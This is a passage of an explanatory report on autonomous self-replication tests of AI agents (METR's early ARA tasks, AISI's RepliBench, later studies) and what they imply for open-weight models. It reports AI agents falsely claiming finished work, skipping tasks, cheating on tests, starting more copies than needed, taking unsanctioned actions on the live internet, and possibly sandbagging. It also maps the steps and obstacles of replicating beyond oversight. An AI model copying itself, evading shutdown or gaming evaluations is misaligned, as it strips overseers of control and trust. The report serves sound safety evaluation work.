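# Autonomous replication tests and what they show about open-weight AI agents

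## What replication tests measure and what public weights change

Autonomous replication tests measure how far an AI system can get, without human help, towards setting up and running copies of itself on other computers. Research groups, AI developers and government institutes have carried them out since 2023, at first mostly on models that only their developers could run. Models that anyone can download need to be considered separately because nobody can recall the files once they are public, and because one of the main obstacles in the tests does not apply to these models.

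A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed during training. Running the model to produce output is called inference, and it requires memory and specialised processors. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets outsiders send requests to a service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, alter and share them.

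By itself a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when programmers wrap it in a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues describe this process in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), an early study for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes out its next action, such as a command for a computer's terminal. The harness executes the command, adds the result to the history and sends everything back to the model so it can choose its next action. A test score therefore measures the model and the harness together, and the same weights can score higher in a better harness. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026), includes both in its definition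 of an agent evaluation.

### The chain of steps

Kinniment and colleagues gave the subject its usual name, autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). On their definition a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its own weights and harness on new machines, and recognise when a strategy has failed and try another. AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides the ground a little differently, into obtaining weights, obtaining resources, replicating onto new machines and persistence. Put in order, the work looks like this:

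1. Obtain a copy of the weights.
2. Obtain machines, or the money to rent them.
3. Install the weights and the harness on a new machine and start the copy.
4. Keep the copy running despite faults, clean-ups and attempts to shut it down.
5. Do it all again from the new machine.

The list has no separate entry for adaptation because an agent may need to adapt at any point. For example, a hosting company might reject a payment or a software package might fail to install, and the agent would have to find another way.

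The last item separates two senses of "replica". In the looser sense, a replica is a copy that answers requests on a new machine. In the stricter sense, it must also be able to copy itself. An agent can still make several copies that run but cannot copy themselves, but then only the original can make more, so stopping it stops the spread.

### What public weights change

Obtaining a closed model's weights means stealing them from a company that guards them. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left this step out of their ARA threshold so that it would bound the risk even after someone had leaked or stolen the weights. Their definition therefore fits open-weight models without adjustment, since the agent or the person who starts it can download the weights. A closed model's failure to get its weights past security measures is not evidence of what an open-weight agent can do.

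Hardware is the harder problem, because an agent that doesn't rely on a company's model service must find machines able to run the model, and these are large and expensive. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, gives the size of a 500-billion-parameter model as about one terabyte in the common 16-bit format. Just holding the model in memory takes thirteen processors with 80 gigabytes each. A model of 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes and fits on one such processor, but smaller models are usually weaker agents, so they tend to be less able to find a machine to run on.

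Running an open-weight model can take substantial hardware even in the laboratory. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used four 80-gigabyte graphics processors for each experiment with an open-weight model. Its experiments with closed models needed none, because those models ran on their developers' servers.

That difference suggests another way to replicate, in which an agent copies only its harness files and rents a model through a service instead of copying the weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes this for agents built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness. The files that distinguish one such agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, and the rest of the software is public. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, even a megabyte of files would transfer in about a second, while a terabyte of weights would take roughly nine days.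 An ordinary cheap server can run the copy.

An agent that rents a closed model needs less hardware but depends more on other companies. Every step its copy takes requires a paid call to the model provider, which can detect and block it. The hosting company can also close the server, and payment firms can cut off funds. An agent that runs downloaded weights on machines it controls doesn't need a model provider, but it still depends on the hosting company and payment firms. An agent could also start on a rented closed model and switch to an open-weight one when its provider blocks it, provided that the open model is good enough to carry on. Because the two methods have different requirements, a test of one is poor evidence about the other. A report that a system "copied itself" means little unless readers know which files it copied and where the inference ran.

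### Component tests, end-to-end tests and inability

A component task covers a single step, such as opening an account with a server company, while an end-to-end test requires one run to complete every step in sequence. RepliBench uses component tasks. AISI says that if models cannot perform all the tasks, they probably cannot replicate autonomously, but success on every task would not guarantee that they can.

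An agent that fails a truly necessary step can't complete the chain, however well it does elsewhere. But passing every step separately doesn't show that it can complete the chain, because separate tests leave out what happens between steps. Testers normally start each component task from a clean state, with the right files in place and often with working credentials. In a continuous run, the agent starts each step with whatever the previous one left behind, which may include a lost password or a badly configured server. It must also work out what the steps are. In a cybersecurity study, *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), three of five models completed all nine tasks of a chain that experts had laid out, but results varied widely when the agents planned the chain themselves.

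End-to-end tests also have weaknesses. If a run stops at the payment stage, testers don't learn whether the agent could have installed the copy. A success is evidence only about the environment in which it happened, and testers often make that environment easier by supplying machines or simulating outside services. Component tests are better for finding the step an agent struggles with and tracking progress on it.

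A model's failure on these tests matters because developers use it to argue that the model is safe to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Nuclear engineers and aircraft makers have long written them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three arguments a developer might use. An inability argument holds that the system cannot do the harmful thing even without safeguards. A control argument holds that it cannot do so with the safeguards in place, and a trustworthiness argument holds that it would behave well even if it could do harm.

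*Safety Cases* (2024) lists secured weights as a prerequisite for both control and trustworthiness arguments, since whoever holds the weights can run the model with the restrictions removed. Published weights don't meet that condition, so developers of open-weight models are left with only the third argument, inability. To rely on it, they have to show that the test tasks are necessary for the harm, that the model fails them even after fine-tuning (further training aimed at those tasks), that the fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if it were there, and that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use.

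That last requirement is especially hard to meet for open-weight models. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer cannot effectively take an open model offline, so the safety argument has to cover later harnesses and fine-tuning. *Safety Cases* recommends a margin of safety, meaning that the model should fail even on easier versions of the task. A narrow failure at release is weak evidence that the model will still fail years later.

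A failed test does not always show that a model lacks the ability being tested. The testers may have put too little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. The model may have underperformed deliberately, though Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of that. The task may be broken, which Anthropic tells developers is the most likely explanation when a frontier model scores zero over many attempts. The failed step may also be unnecessary. For example, an agent does not need to pass a bank's identity check to replicate if it can rent a server from a company that runs no such check.

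### What the percentages mean

Agents do not behave identically from run to run, so testers give them several attempts at a task. The usual summary is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

AISI reports its main RepliBench results as the number of task families on which a model's pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, exceeds 50%. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, setting 1 − (1 − p)^10 equal to 0.5 gives p = 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 0.067. A model exactly at the threshold succeeds on roughly 7% of single attempts, which is far from reliable.

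The 7% figure applies to one task with a fixed success rate. For a group of tasks, pass@k is an average over different success rates, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) explains, so agents with the same pass@10 of 50% can be quite different. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest has a pass@10 of 50%, and its success rate on a single attempt is also 50%. Across all possible mixtures, the average single-attempt success rate lies between 7% and 50%. With fifty attempts per task, an agent that succeeds 7% of the time on every task reaches about 97%, while the agent that can do only half the tasks stays at 50% however many attempts it gets. Real sets of problems tend to fall between these extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows mathematically that when enough problems have success rates close to zero, the average improves with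 k far more slowly than a single rate would predict.

Pass@10 suits tasks that an agent can safely retry, such as reinstalling software. It is less suitable when one failure could rule out another attempt, since a company that catches an agent using a false identity document may not let it try again. For work that has to succeed every time, such as keeping a server paid for and online, a better measure is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which Anthropic writes as pass^k. At a 75% success rate per attempt, the chance of three successes in a row is 42%.

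The same multiplication applies to a chain of steps. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of five independent steps, its chance of completing all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Allowing one independent retry at each step raises the chance of completing a step to 96% and the chance of completing all five to 82%.

Evidence on whether independence describes real agents is mixed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant rate of failure per unit of task length was enough to explain METR's data on longer tasks. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes Ord's later conclusion that the rate of failure probably falls as a task goes on, but objects that this could be an illusion. If some tasks are harder than others, the hard ones produce most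 of the early failures, and the longest runs are mainly on easy tasks.

Direct measurement also provides evidence against simply multiplying the success rates of individual steps. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long sequences of dependent software operations, the model GPT-5.5 passed single segments 94.9% of the time. If segments succeeded independently, it would pass a chain of twenty about 35% of the time, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from grading, because full chains did not have to pass every intermediate check applied to single segments. That leniency is arguably appropriate for replication, since what matters is whether a working copy exists at the end. The 33% is therefore a baseline for comparison. The true figure would be higher if the agent recovered from errors and lower if mistakes carried over from one step to the next.

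### Capability and propensity

Everything so far concerns capability, which is what an agent can do when told to. Propensity is what it does unprompted. Kinniment and colleagues set out to test only capability, so when a model refused a task, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to proceed and then let the run continue. Propensity can still lower a capability score in runs that don't show any lack of ability. For example, AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks on which they had taken no action, and others refuse after noticing that the environment was simulated.

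Zhang and colleagues tried to measure propensity directly. Their agents managed an online service and could start more copies of it, but the instructions never mentioned replication, a design that *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also used. When the service was overloaded, the open-weight Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4 both started new copies in all ten trials, but only Qwen started more than the job required, which it did every time. In another setting, where an automated process was shutting copies down, Claude started more than required in nine out of ten trials and Qwen in none.

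Even with so few trials, swings of that size are hard to attribute to chance, and they suggest that an agent's propensity to replicate in one situation predicts little about its propensity in another. The excess copies are harder to interpret, since an agent may simply misjudge how many a job needs. "Replication" here meant enlarging a service inside a cluster of machines that the agent already ran. The agent didn't have to obtain weights or pay for servers, so the experiment measures its inclination to replicate but provides little evidence about whether it could complete the chain of steps.

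Evidence that a model is unlikely to try to replicate is less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because anyone who downloads the weights can instruct the agent to replicate, or fine-tune away its reluctance, without asking the developer. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions one enthusiast who already wants to build self-replicating agents and release them. AISI suggested that, for frontier models in general, the main barriers to escaping human oversight may be their limited capabilities rather than their motivations. When a human supplies the motive, limited capability is the only one of these two barriers that remains.

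## METR's first twelve tasks

The study that gave autonomous replication and adaptation its name came from ARC Evals, the evaluation team of the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* recounts that the team announced in September 2023 that it would become an independent organisation. It is now METR. The team already had partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models, and it wanted a way to give early warning of systems that could gather resources and copy themselves with no clear limit. Kinniment and colleagues presented their twelve tasks as a pilot for testing larger models later. Their results do not include the much-repeated episode in which GPT-4 dealt with a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit, which came from an earlier round of testing.

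### The agents and the rules

The team built four agents from two closed models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4. The harnesses let the models run terminal commands and use a web browser. The team used two versions of GPT-4, an early one and the one OpenAI launched after fine-tuning it to be more helpful and less harmful.

In earlier rounds, human overseers could correct slips that looked trivial, but the pilot ended that practice. Overseers still replaced refusals and kept the agents' emails from reaching outsiders. The team counted a task as completed only if the agent reached the end by itself, and agents sometimes came close and then failed on something very small.

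Each agent had only one attempt at a task, so an agent that failed in the pilot might still have been likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts.

### The tasks and the results

The table orders the tasks by how far agents got with them in 2023, a rough guide to difficulty. The last five are hard to rank because no agent completed any of them. The final column gives the results of an independent reproduction.

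| Task | Related part of replication | Kinniment and colleagues | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a password in a computer's files | Credentials | Completed | Completed after rewording |
| List the ten most-read BBC articles | General web use | Completed | Completed |
| Find a vote count on Wikipedia | General web use | Completed | Completed |
| Make a phone call through an online service | Use of outside services | Completed | Completed |
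| Create a Bitcoin wallet | Money | Not completed | Completed |
| Count the dogs in an image | Adaptation | Not completed | Partly completed |
| Set up the model GPT-J on a rented server | Installing a model | Partly completed by one agent | Not completed |
| Find two new employees of a company and their email addresses | Research on people | Not completed | Not completed |
| Write a language-model agent | Copying a harness | Not completed | Not completed |
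| Make the agent restart with its machine | Persistence | Not completed | Not attempted |
| Obtain a student's login by a deceptive email | Credentials | Not completed | Not attempted |
| Fine-tune the model LLaMA-7B to handle longer texts | Improving a model | Not completed | Not attempted |

The agents completed four tasks, all of them short and of a kind any computer assistant might do. They had much more trouble with tasks that involved several stages that depended on one another.

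Setting up GPT-J, an open-source model from 2021, was the task closest to installing a replica. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, or about 12 gigabytes in 16-bit format. The agent received an Amazon cloud account, so it did not have to open or pay for one. It had to configure a server, install the supporting software and write some simple code. GPT-J stood in for the agent's own weights, which it did not have, and was far too weak to run an agent itself. An open-weight agent could download its own weights instead, so for it the task is very close to installing a real replica, except that the files are usually much larger.

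Two other tasks concerned the harness. One was to build a new agent that would call OpenAI's model service, and the other was to write a script that would restart the agent whenever its machine restarted. No agent completed either task. Together, the tasks resemble the method in which a copy rents its model from a provider. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) counts only three of the twelve tasks as directly related to self-replication, including these two.

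The tasks on money and credentials covered less than their names suggest. A Bitcoin wallet lets an agent receive money, but no task required it to earn any. The deceptive-email task was harder and more realistic. Its target was a real student who had volunteered, though the team intercepted the agent's messages and played the student's part. The agent had an email account and a debit card. The agents drafted emails and partly built false websites, but they made serious errors and none completed the task.

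### The independent reproduction

*Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes a new GPT-4 agent that a programmer wrote later in 2023 and tested on nine of the tasks. The agent ran on the programmer's laptop and had access to Amazon's cloud and a telephone service, but no debit card or email address. It completed the same four tasks as the original agents and also created a Bitcoin wallet.

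In the dog task, the agent sometimes wrote a working program that sent the picture to an image-recognition service, but then it misread the reply and reported one dog instead of three. In the GPT-J task, it started a server a couple of times and tried to send it a command, but never got one to run. When asked to write another agent, it produced a program too simple to do the job. It also objected to looking for a user's password until the programmer reworded the request, which was a matter of willingness more than ability.

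The reproduction confirmed that the original results did not depend on one team's software. But it used the same model, so it provided no independent evidence about other models. Its programmer could also edit each command and result before the agent continued, which makes the successes slightly weaker evidence of autonomy. The differences on the wallet and GPT-J tasks suggest that outcomes on tasks near the limit of GPT-4's ability depended on the harness or on luck.

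### What the failures could not rule out

Kinniment and colleagues thought it unlikely that casual users of Claude or GPT-4 could create dangerous autonomous agents. They did not claim that their agents had shown everything the models could do. They also warned that unless developers ran further tests during training, their own tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models, such as those with a hundred times the effective computing power.

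METR warned that it expected fine-tuning the existing models to produce substantially more competent agents, even if the fine-tuning wasn't aimed at replication. There was some evidence for this in GPT-4, whose launch version had been fine-tuned for other purposes and completed three more tasks than the early version. That comparison is suggestive at best because each version attempted each task only once. METR later studied the effect of such post-training improvements more directly.

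*Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* had already cited Llama 2, whose public weights made it easy to fine-tune. For open-weight models, the pilot's failures therefore supported only the narrower conclusion that particular agents, built with limited effort, could not complete these tasks in 2023.

### From replication to task length

After the pilot, a researcher from the team proposed a more concrete danger threshold in *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, and asked whether its tasks were set too early or too late to be useful. METR returned to the subject in its 2024 threat model of rogue replication, but its regular testing moved towards general ability. By March 2025 its test suite included tasks related to replication, cyberattacks, AI research and ordinary software engineering, and METR summarised the results in one number.

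That number is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Many of the tasks come from HCAST, a suite of software tasks that METR published in March 2025. METR's *Time horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR still considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

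The measure can track progress over years, whereas the twelve tasks gave only a handful of passes and failures. But it largely no longer measures replication. METR now describes the measure's tasks as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on abilities that could speed up AI research.

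A long time horizon is only indirect evidence about replication, partly because it is an average across tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a long horizon could still fail every time at renting a server. The horizon also measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can keep operating, so a two-hour horizon is little help in predicting whether a copy would still be running after a month.

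METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can check, and the agents it tested did worse on messier work. Replication is messier because it involves companies that may reject a customer or close an account. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar weakness in the latest update, in which METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on time horizons greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that agents can complete. His evidence concerns research, not replication, but both involve work outside a prepared test environment.

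The error could also be in the opposite direction. An expert may be able to install a model fairly quickly, so an agent might not need a time horizon of days to do it, especially if someone had prepared the software beforehand.

### METR's tests of open-weight models

METR tested several open-weight models on its general suites in 2025. Its *Evaluation reports* lists reports on DeepSeek-V3 in February, DeepSeek-R1 in March and a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models in June, all done without involving the Chinese companies that made the models.

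The R1 test is the most informative about replication. It used 76 tasks that took people between five minutes and eight hours each, and METR gave the model at least five attempts at nearly every one. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) puts R1's 50% time horizon at about 35 minutes and V3's at just under 33, roughly the level of the leading models of September 2024. No model in the comparison had an 80% horizon above 20 minutes. METR did not find strong evidence that R1 could replicate and adapt autonomously. Because METR had designed all the tasks to be easier than real replication, it regarded failure as a good sign that a model lacked dangerous autonomous abilities.

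R1 also sometimes invented the output of a tool it had not used, and it often failed to repair its own code over several attempts. An agent that believes a server is running when it isn't, or can't fix a failed installation, will need help to replicate. METR suspected that some of these faults came from a lack of training for agent work. Less than a week of adjustments to the harness had noticeably improved R1's scores on practice tasks, and METR thought further training could raise its abilities significantly. The test therefore showed what R1 did after moderate elicitation, but an argument that R1 is unable to replicate needs stronger evidence. The test also didn't cover installing the weights, because METR used a copy of R1 that another company was already hosting.

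Later models did better. METR found that the DeepSeek models of mid-2025 were similar to the leading models of late 2024. It added OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to its time-horizon page in August 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November. The forum discussion *How far behind are open models* gives the Kimi model's time horizons as 58 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%.

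Equal proportional increases in these figures may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. For longer tasks, difficulty rose steadily with length. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. The open-weight models that METR tested in 2025 had time horizons only just above 30 minutes.

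Every model that METR added to its time-horizon page between February and May 2026 was closed. METR says its capacity is limited and that it does not try to cover every capable model. Open-weight models are also harder to test because METR must find a hosting company that runs them correctly and does not keep its private test tasks. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a Mozilla estimate that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones in September 2026. Mozilla got this figure by fitting a trend to METR's data, not by running a new replication test.

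## RepliBench: twenty families of component tasks

METR's regular testing moved away from replication, but AISI built a set of tests devoted to it, RepliBench, which it published in April 2025. RepliBench has 20 task families, each testing an ability that an agent would need to replicate itself. AISI's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in the text and 86 in a diagram caption, without explaining the difference. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main result, because AISI counted families.

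### From a fault tree to test tasks

AISI derived the families using a modified version of fault tree analysis, which engineers use to study accidents. An engineer writes the accident at the top of a diagram, lists the events that could lead directly to it, and then lists the causes of each event, stopping at failures simple enough to examine one at a time. AISI's tree starts with autonomous replication instead and first divides it into the four domains of weights, resources, replication and persistence. AISI kept dividing these until it could test each end point, and the end points became the 20 families.

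An ordinary fault tree combines events in two ways. Events meet at an AND gate if all of them have to happen, and at an OR gate if any one of them is enough. For two independent events with probabilities p and q, the chance of passing each gate is

AND: p × q

OR: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

A failed test matters more when a gate requires all of its tasks than when it requires only one. Suppose a gate for getting a server has two tasks, and an agent succeeds at one half the time and always fails the other. The agent will get a server half the time if either task is enough, but never if both are required. AISI's claim that a model probably can't replicate unless it can perform all the tasks assumes that every task is necessary, and AISI limits the claim to "the model we are considering". The claim would be weaker if the tree left out a route to replication.

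The tasks range from creating a Bitcoin wallet and sending a payment to building software that controls a network of machines. Some families have easier and harder variants. In the weight-theft family, for example, the agent must copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures. These measures vary in strength, and in some variants the weights are encrypted.

### Why AISI simulated outside services

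AISI ran the tests in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and simulated payment processors, cloud companies and other outside services where it could. For instance, an agent opening a cloud account had to complete simulated email and text-message verification.

The sandbox was a safety measure, because without it agents would have placed orders with real companies and sent them false identity documents. Events the following year showed that the concern was reasonable. AISI ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times in 2026, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

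Simulation also makes it easier to compare models over time, because a real website may change between one test and the next. But a simulated company is usually easier to get past than a real one, because it has no staff who might look at an unusual account a week later and close it. A simulated person may also be easier to talk out of money than a real one. Some models identified the test environment as a simulation, which affected their scores.

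### The results of spring 2025

AISI tested seven leading models. The best of them had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, but on the hardest variants of only 9.

AISI concluded that the models could not yet perform every component of replication, but that the latest ones could "reliably succeed" at many of the core tasks. A model can reach the threshold by succeeding on about 7% of single attempts, so reaching it doesn't establish reliability. The count of 15 is better read as the number of families in which the best model could sometimes succeed.

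Models did best when a task had a well-defined interface. They could navigate hosting companies' websites, choose a suitably sized server and handle cryptocurrency. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but failed the identity check completely. AISI named three main remaining obstacles: identity checks, the more realistic defences around model weights, and setting up a robust, lasting agent installation from scratch. It expected later models to score substantially higher on the identity check, because image generation had improved since the tests.

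### Recursive replication

The Recursive Replication family comes closest to covering the whole of replication. The agent has to create and start copies of itself across a network of machines. Each copy needs model weights set up to answer requests and a script that runs the agent. The test then checks whether the copy can do the same task, as the stricter sense of "replica" requires.

This is considerably harder than installing one copy. If an agent installs a working copy 70% of the time and its copies do equally well, both generations succeed in 49% of attempts. The agent must also give the copy everything it needs to replicate, including the weights, the script, the instructions and access to the next machine. If the agent leaves one of these out, the copy may still answer requests well, and the mistake will appear only when the copy tries to replicate.

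Ordering a server is easier than installing a model, probably because the seller's website lists the options, flags mistakes in the form and confirms the order. The installation offers less guidance. The weights have to fit into the machine's memory, the software that runs them has to suit the processors, and the script has to be able to reach the model. A mistake in one part often produces an error message in another. Sometimes it produces no message, and the agent has to think to test the installation.

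The same difference appeared in later tests. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for the five best models in the third quarter of that year. The table shows the highest score in each domain.

| Domain | Highest score, third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Obtaining computing power | 84% |
| Obtaining weights | 80% |
| Persistence | 70% |
| Replicating onto new machines | 46% |

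AISI describes the models as struggling with both replication onto machines and persistence. The highest scores in each domain suggest that the models were much weaker at replication onto machines, though those scores may have come from different models.

### Task avoidance

Some failures in RepliBench may not reflect a lack of ability. Besides the false claims of success and the refusals in simulated environments, AISI saw models quietly skip important parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. Other models handed in incomplete solutions or ended their runs early, despite instructions not to.

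AISI did not estimate how much this lowered the scores. Suppose a model can do a task 30% of the time when it tries, but avoids the task in half of its attempts. Its success rate per attempt falls from 30% to 15%, while its pass@10 falls only from 97% to 80%. Occasional avoidance would therefore rarely move a family below the 50% mark, though a model that refuses every time would score zero even on tasks it can do.

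Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, would be more worrying. AISI later used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found no written reasoning about deliberately doing badly. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. AISI accepts that its monitor could have missed sandbagging, but the avoidance in RepliBench more likely came from a mixture of trained caution and ordinary unreliability.

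AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals that developers train into an open-weight model, so a score lowered by refusals underestimates what the modified agent could do. Removing refusals would not necessarily stop an agent from giving up early or wrongly believing that it had finished.

Scores can also be too high. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* described AISI's tests of five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. All five tried to get around the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, for example by searching online for the answers. These were newer models on different tasks, so the percentages don't apply to RepliBench. But the tests show that an automated check can count a shortcut as a success, and that correcting only for avoidance could overstate what a model can do.

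### From under 5% to over 60%

AISI has also used RepliBench to track progress over time. According to AISI, the best model from early 2023 had a success rate of less than 5%, and by the summer of 2025 two models, both closed, had passed 60%.

These percentages come from 11 of the 20 families, which together cover all four domains. AISI normally gave each model ten attempts at every task, recorded the share that succeeded and averaged the shares across tasks. This measure is more demanding than pass@10: a task that a model completes in three attempts out of ten counts as only 0.3 in the average, though a 30% success rate corresponds to a pass@10 of 97%. The 60% is not directly comparable to the 15 families out of 20 (75%), because the two figures measure different things.

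The rise is too large to be a statistical accident. AISI calculates the standard error by dividing the spread of success rates across tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. With only 11 results averaging 60%, the standard error would be at most about 15 percentage points, and it would be smaller if AISI counted the individual tasks in each family separately. But AISI warns against reading much into small differences between models.

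AISI does not list the 11 families it averaged or explain why it left out the other nine, so it is unclear whether the average includes the identity check that every model failed in the spring. A model could also average 60% without ever completing some of the tasks necessary for replication.

AISI thinks its tests may underestimate models' maximum capabilities, because it often cannot fine-tune the models, does not give them as much computing power as they could use, and does not always build a special harness. In 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes both its measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. However, the tasks are simplified, and AISI considered the models of 2025 unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without being detected.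 AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not mean that a model would try to replicate of its own accord.

AISI has not published a newer figure. Its list of posts up to late October 2026 contains neither a second *Frontier AI Trends Report* nor new RepliBench scores. Its public work that year mostly covered cyberattacks and how agents behave under test, including a benchmark of whether agents can break out of a sandbox. AISI also reported that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. If replication skills improved at anything like that rate, the 2025 results are well below what the best models can do now.

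### What an open-weight agent inherits

AISI's announcement does not name the seven models or say whether any had public weights. The accompanying paper identifies the best one as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic. AISI's later chart of the trend marks open-weight models separately from closed ones, so at least some open-weight models took the 11 evaluations. Because AISI withheld their names, readers cannot match the chart's scores to particular open-weight models. The list of tasks still applies to open-weight models, though the five families that AISI described in detail apply to different degrees.

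| Task family | What the agent must do | Finding in spring 2025 | For an open-weight agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Exfiltration | Copy model weights past security measures | Models struggled with the more realistic defences | Unnecessary |
| AWS Signup | Open an account with Amazon's cloud service | Models were good at using such websites | Needed if it rents there |
| Pass KYC Check | Satisfy a simple identity check with a false document | Every model failed | Needed only where a seller checks |
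| Recursive Replication | Install copies that can copy themselves | Models struggled with this domain | Essential, with the full weights |
| Command & Control | Build software to direct a network of machines | Models struggled with this domain | Useful for directing many copies |

An open-weight agent almost never needs to steal its own weights, because the new machine can download the public model. But if the agent's owner has fine-tuned the model privately, the agent would also have to copy those changes, since the public download contains only the original model. An agent inside a sandbox would still need a way to reach the outside world, though it would have much less to send.

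Replication is easier when an agent doesn't have to steal weights, but excluding the weights domain lowers the average of the highest domain scores from 70% across four domains to 67% across three. This is because the best model did better at obtaining weights than at most other things. A high overall score can therefore depend a good deal on a skill that an open-weight agent doesn't need.

The task families on accounts, identity, payment and persistence apply to both kinds of agent, but the open-weight agent has to pay for a larger machine.

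Installation becomes more important for an open-weight agent, which has to set up its full weights as well as its harness, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. RepliBench's Recursive Replication tests a similar kind of installation. The closed models that took it probably could not have installed their own weights, because AISI accesses such models through their developers' services. They would have had to install another model, as METR's agents did with GPT-J.

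The highest of the four domain scores, 46%, is thus the most relevant to an open-weight agent, but it is hard to say whether such an agent would do worse or better. It might do worse because its model is less capable or its weights are larger than those in the test. It might do better because popular open models have public installation instructions and free software that already supports them.

The gap in general ability between open and closed models allows a rough estimate of how open models would score on RepliBench. In late 2025, AISI put open models between four and eight months behind closed ones. The eight-month figure came from METR's time horizons, and AISI suggested that open models might have more trouble with long agent tasks than with ordinary benchmarks. If the lag on RepliBench was similar, the best open-weight models would have passed 60% by about early 2026. That is a guess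 based on other tests, and the lag could easily be longer for installation, where one mistake can ruin a long series of steps.

Tests of copying specifically provide more direct evidence. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark of replication and persistence in a controlled command-line environment, tested eight models on a set of tasks and recorded success in 65% of model-task combinations. Its definition of replication assumes a device that the agent can already reach, so the figure does not measure the ability to find one. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), three open-weight Qwen models installed their weights, inference software and harness on new machines, and the replicas repeated the process. Zhou and Freeman (2026) report results for smaller models in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. A model with 9 billion parameters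 got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware, while models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

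## Opening accounts, passing identity checks and paying for servers

An agent needs access to a machine before it can install anything on it. Agents in some laboratory tests have broken into machines, but the usual method is to rent one from a hosting company. The agent has to sign up with an email address and a phone number, show that it is not a bot, possibly prove its identity, pay, choose a suitable machine and earn enough to renew the rental. Most of these steps were among the easier parts of replication in AISI's 2025 tests, but no model passed the identity check. However, those tests used simulated companies, and agents that have tried to earn money from real customers have done badly.

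The person who starts an open-weight agent can do some of this work for it, such as opening an account in their own name or paying for the first server. Later copies of the agent may not have this help, so tests of what an agent can do alone matter most for those copies.

### Signing up and passing for human

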